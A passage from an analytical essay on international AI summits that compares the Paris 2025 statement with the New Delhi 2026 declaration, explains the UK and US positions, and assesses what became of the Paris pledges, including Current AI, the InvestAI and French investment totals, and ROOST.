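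British officials denied that they were following Washington. "This isn't about the US", the spokesman said. According to the Irish Examiner, officials also said Downing Street was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to believe, because The Times had reported the American conditions the day before.

The British explanation describes the text accurately. The governance paragraph calls only for "a global reflection", and the words "national security" do not appear. The drafters have a partial defense in the footnote to the Council's copy, since a statement about civil AI would not deal with armies. But the security questions the British had raised at Bletchley were about terrorists and criminals misusing civilian models, and the Paris statement contained almost nothing on those. The environment cannot have been the reason the United Kingdom refused to sign, because it joined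 the summit's coalition for sustainable AI. It also backed a separate statement on cybersecurity.

Those are reasons to find the statement weak, but governments often sign weak statements. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC that "it's difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". An unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had little strategic room to do anything but follow the United States. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that Britain "should strongly consider also declining" if the Americans refused to sign.

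There is also evidence that Britain was acting independently of Washington. That same week Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington and would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including American ones. The government cared about those policies but not about the Paris Statement. Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium, and if Britain had signed, the United States would have been the only G7 country to refuse. The government probably did think the text was poor, and also saw that rejecting it would do Britain little harm and might please the Americans.

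Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. This supports the official account, since ministers must already have been moving toward security when they refused to sign. The change was also bound to please Vance. On the day of the refusal, Downing Street was still promising to support "our AI Safety Institute". The American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name later in 2025, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

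### Both countries signed in New Delhi

The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 AI Impact Summit, which provides a test of these explanations. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture. News reports give lower totals because some governments joined late. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia are on the official list this time, and Turkey is again missing.

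| | Paris Statement, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | In the title and the priorities | The word does not appear; "access" and "democratizing" take its place |
| Environment | Sustainable AI is a priority | Energy-efficient AI; the word "sustainable" does not appear |
| United Nations | Resolutions, the compact, the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel | No mention |
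| Human rights and gender equality | Both mentioned | Neither mentioned |
| Safety | Three sentences, with praise for Bletchley and Seoul | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; the word "safety" does not appear |
| "Voluntary" | Once, about the companies' earlier promises | Ten times |

Even the declaration's headings seem to have lost sensitive words. India had set up working groups on "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but the corresponding parts of the declaration are called "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The wording was in place before the summit, since it appears in the draft dated 10 February in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It suited the Americans very well, but it is not known whether India chose it for that reason.

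Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may accept soft, voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. That is probably right about American policy, but it does not explain why the United States signed India's text after refusing the Paris Statement, which was not binding either. The difference was in the content. India's text left out the UN, sustainability as a goal and the language of inclusion.

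The comparison reflects less well on Britain. The New Delhi declaration has no section on global governance, and on security the signatories say little more than that understanding "potential security aspects remains important". By the standards Downing Street applied in Paris, it should have refused again. The government may have changed its mind about the value of such texts, or wanted to please India, but the most obvious difference is that this time the US signed too.

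### Has the administration changed its position?

The US position on international governance has hardened. In Paris, Vance asked for better international regimes. In New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance outright, while praising Vance for trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He offered other countries American technology and help paying for it. The administration also prefers agreements with partners it chooses. India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains that includes the United Kingdom, around the time of the New Delhi summit (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). In November 2026, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). This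 is close to what Vance described in Paris when he spoke of working with allies to keep AI from adversaries.

The US has moved somewhat on domestic rules. Kratsios said that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI in America, and that frameworks protecting the public were "necessary to earn the public's trust". Macron had said almost the same thing in reply to Vance in Paris.

Vance returned to the subject in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning publicly about the dangers of their own technology. He felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. He had made the same argument about incumbents in Paris, but it was weaker now because Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down, including his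 own company, which would be an unlikely way to protect its lead.

Two weeks later, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance dismissed the fear that AI might take over as "doomerism", without giving an argument. But IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he also conceded frontier models' "remarkable ability" to help hackers break into systems, a danger he had not raised in Paris. He wanted to rely on competition and product liability law first and add other measures if they failed. He said regulations "can actually make us safer" if they were careful and deliberate.

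## What was announced in Paris, and what became of it?

Most of the money announced in Paris was for data centres and AI companies. Macron announced 109 billion euros for France, and the European Commission announced 200 billion for the whole EU. Current AI, the public-interest partnership that Bouverot had wanted as the summit's main result, started with pledges of 400 million dollars, or about 387 million euros. The French investment figure was about 280 times as large, though the comparison is a little unfair because investors hope to get their money back and donors do not.

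### Tisné and the case for Current AI

Martin Tisné, who led the summit's public-interest theme, founded Current AI. He had spent much of his career trying to open up government data, and helped set up the Open Government Partnership, whose member countries promise transparency reforms. By the time of the summit he ran the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, lists him as a board member.

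Tisné was therefore France's envoy for the theme, the head of one of the main funders and the founder of the organization that received the money. This unusual combination probably explains why his theme was the only one to produce an institution, since the other envoys did not bring a funder.

Tisné thought public-interest AI lacked data more than computing power, according to *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025). Most of the data that might help a model find cancer treatments, or help citizens analyze government policy, is not on the internet. Governments hold some of it and could create more, if they protected people's privacy. Tisné also wanted to fund open-source tools, independent audits, and small models for particular uses, which take less energy and are easier to check for bias. He said the market could still go "either way", toward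 a few firms with closed models or toward open models.

The argument about data is convincing for medicine and for languages with little written text online, but less so for general-purpose assistants, because the leading companies also have far more computing power and staff. Macron saw the problem somewhat differently. In the launch announcement, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), he promised partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power", and the first benefit he named was "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe".

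Many civil society groups criticized the plan, arguing that an open ecosystem would fail unless governments also acted on competition, according to AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). A free model still has to run on somebody's servers and reach people through somebody's phone or app store, and the same few companies own most of these. The Paris signatories said they wanted to avoid market concentration but announced no measures against it.

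### Who pledged the 400 million dollars?

France pledged 100 million euros, about a quarter of the total, although some accounts attribute the whole sum to France. The other core partners were the AI Collaborative, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, Google and Salesforce. Smaller supporters included Hugging Face and the Japanese start-up Sakana AI.

Eight more governments joined as country partners: Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. According to the announcement, they "committed to supporting the partnership", but it lists no amounts for them. The plan was for governments to provide half of the money, industry a quarter and philanthropy a quarter. If that split applied to the first 400 million dollars, governments owed 200 million, and France, the only government among the core partners, had covered about half of that.

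It was also unclear what form the money took. Kahn called it an endowment, which normally means a fund that an institution already holds and can use to support itself. The partnership called it an investment. "Commitments" is more accurate. According to a listing on Granted AI, a database of grants, they are spread over five years, which would come to 80 million dollars a year.

The long-term target is 2.5 billion dollars in five years, which includes the first 400 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. Fundraising seems to have stalled since. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reported in July 2026 that commitments were just over 400 million dollars, about the same as on the first day. To reach the target by early 2030, the partnership would have to raise about 2.1 billion dollars more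 in about three and a half years.

Current AI took eleven months after its launch to get a permanent chief executive. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was looking for a chief executive that July (Current AI, 2025). Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026. Bdeir, an engineer from Lebanon, had founded littleBits, which made electronic building blocks for children, and later led AI strategy at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. In an MIT Solve interview, *Open Source Is Mischief* (Graham), she called Current AI "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once", and admitted that this made it complicated to run.

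### What has Current AI done with the money?

By July 2026, 17 months after the summit, Current AI had granted 3.2 million dollars to four recipients, according to Stanciuc. That is less than one percent of the commitments. A new funder needs time to hire people and choose projects, and Current AI also spends money building things itself. But its founder said in Paris that there was only "a critical window" in which to act. Since then, the companies it hopes to offer an alternative to have released several generations of models.

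Current AI's priorities have also shifted. For 2025 it had three priority programmes, for under-represented languages, health, and audit and accountability, and it also listed several other areas, including children and the climate. Under Bdeir's strategy of "fund, build, bridge", it gives grants, assembles its own open technology from hardware to applications, and connects the people who work on such projects. Audit is no longer a separate heading, though Granted AI notes in its listing that components must be auditable. Granted AI also warns applicants that Current AI has published no regular calls for proposals, grant sizes or deadlines, and has mostly worked through direct contacts.

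One grant programme is for preserving culture. Bdeir told Graham she had asked an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends a day of fasting in Ramadan. The image showed tiny portions, orange hummus and no water. She put this down partly to training data full of Western images of the Arab world. The example is minor, but it supports Tisné's point about data.

The first thing Current AI helped build was Suno Sutra, a translation device with an open-source design. It launched the device at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, which supplied the language models. Bouverot was among the speakers at the launch session, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*. The device is a direct result of the partnership between the two co-chairs, and it serves the kind of user Modi talked about in Paris.

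The second product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that developers built in seven weeks as the first step of a planned 12-month effort. It avoids presenting itself as a person, shows users how much time and energy they have spent, lets them delete all their data with one click and displays the tools it uses during a conversation. It runs on Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre had already built with public support. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* says Current AI chose the model for its data provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability.

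General ability is not on that list, and Apertus is well behind the best commercial models. Alpha Chat shows that a small team can make a decent product from public components, but it does not yet give most people a reason to leave ChatGPT. Bdeir seems to understand this. She says nobody will buy openness for its safety benefits alone, and that its main selling point now is "resilience and sovereignty", because many governments worry about depending on American companies.

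That pitch is in some tension with the list of funders, which includes Google. Stanciuc quotes Bdeir as answering that "they're not investors, they're funders", so they expect no return. That answers the concern about profit, but a funder can still decline to renew a grant. This risk is small while Current AI's products are experiments, but it would grow if one of them took customers from Google.

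### What kind of money were the investment pledges?

Macron's 109 billion euros and the Commission's 200 billion each combined very different things. Two sources account for about half or more of the French figure, and a private pledge accounts for three quarters of the European one.

| Pledge | Amount, billion euros | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| **France: 109 billion** | | |
| United Arab Emirates | 30 to 50 | 28% to 46% |
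| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | 20 | 18% |
| All other investors | 39 to 59 | 36% to 54% |
| **European Union: 200 billion** | | |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | 150 | 75% |
| European Commission | 50 | 25% |

Together, the Emirati and Brookfield pledges make up 46 to 64 percent of the French total. The low and high figures for the Emirati pledge alone differ by 20 billion euros, so nobody could have known the total to the nearest billion. Macron compared the total with Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar American data centre project announced three weeks earlier, whose backers had not raised all of their money either.

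"Private investment" is also a loose description. The Emirati pledge, the largest of the summit, came out of an agreement that the French and Emirati governments signed days earlier, and the investor, MGX, is a fund set up by the government of Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 MGX formed a joint venture with Mistral, the American chipmaker Nvidia and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, to build a very large computing campus near Paris. The partners put the cost of the first phase at 8.5 billion euros, between 17 and 28 percent of what the Emirates had pledged. They planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open the campus in 2028, three years after the summit.

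Part of Brookfield's 20 billion euros was meant to expand a business it already owned. It had bought Data4, a French data centre company, in 2023, and planned to put about 15 billion euros into data centres, largely through Data4. The summit may still have made the investment larger or earlier. But the announced total has no baseline, so we can't tell from it how much of the money France would have received without a summit.

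It is also hard to say how much of the 109 billion investors have dropped, because the pledges are not binding and companies seldom announce that they have lost interest in a site. Building permits, grid connections and finished data halls would be useful to count, but the headline figure was never broken down into these.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the European total under the name InvestAI. She added 50 billion euros to the 150 billion that investors had separately set aside for AI in Europe over five years through the EU AI Champions Initiative. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led that initiative, and more than 60 European companies signed on, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Volkswagen, as Euronews (2025) reported. Since the investors choose the projects and invest for profit, they would have spent some of the 150 billion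 anyway.

The initiative has also acted as a lobby. In July 2025 it published an open letter in which the heads of more than 40 companies asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The request fitted Macron's appeal for simpler rules but had little to do with the money promised in Paris.

The Commission's share was public money, but much of it was not new. The Commission said the initial funding would come from existing EU programmes such as Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and Digital Europe. The most specific part was 20 billion euros, meant to combine public and private money, for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Companies and governments showed plenty of interest, with 76 preliminary proposals by June 2025. The formal competition, planned for the end of that year, was delayed until 2026.

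In a later panel discussion on access to computing power, Tisné warned against "white elephant" data centres that stand underused, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. His warning is a reason to be careful about judging the Paris announcements by their size. He wanted more of the money to go to open-source software and to ways of sharing data safely. He was mostly concerned about countries that buy hardware before they have the people and data to use it, but investors in France could also end up with underused data centres if demand or the supply of cheap electricity falls short.

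### The smaller initiatives

France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU led the **Coalition for Sustainable AI**, which started with 11 countries, five international organizations and 37 technology companies, including Nvidia, IBM and the French electricity company EDF. It works on research and on common ways to measure AI's environmental effects. Member companies do not have to use less energy, which helps explain how Nvidia could join while selling chips for ever larger data centres. Better measurements would still be useful, because companies publish little about how much energy their models use.

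The **energy observatory** was the first of the announced projects to launch. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, opened it in April 2025. It tracks how much electricity data centres use and how the energy industry applies AI. The report published with it projected that data centres would more than double their consumption by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than Japan uses. The agency already had the staff and had held a conference on the subject in December 2024, so the summit probably sped up work that was already under way.

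The **network of observatories on jobs** was an agreement to share research among national bodies that study AI at work. France's labour ministry and the research institute Inria had already started one such body, LaborIA, in 2021, so the network needed little money, but it also had no budget or staff comparable to the energy agency's. Sharing results helps when each country has limited evidence, but it does not provide the retraining that Bouverot and Modi had both said workers would need.

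**ROOST** (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) makes free software that platforms can use to find and report child sexual abuse material and other harmful content. OpenAI, Google, Discord and the games company Roblox backed it, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics helped start it. It had raised 27 million dollars for its first four years, much less than Current AI. It has since released Osprey, a system first built at Discord that lets moderators write rules for spotting abuse and investigate what the rules catch. In October 2025 it worked with OpenAI on open models that sort content according to a platform's own policy. Large platforms already had similar tools, so ROOST mainly helps small ones that could not afford to develop them.

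### Did the organizers deliver?

Bouverot had asked for concrete actions, and by that standard the small projects have done better than the large ones. ROOST and the energy observatory each had a narrow task and an organization ready to carry it out, and both produced something usable within a year. The investment totals had no common deadline, and no one could be held to them. Current AI falls in between. It has working prototypes and would probably not exist without the summit, but it has distributed very little of the money it became known for.

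The organizers could easily have published a list of the pledges, with the amount, investor and date for each, and asked India to review it a year later. That would have made all of this easier to judge. The Paris Statement instead left the follow-up to a series of other conferences and put nobody in charge of it, much as the organizers had done with the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul.
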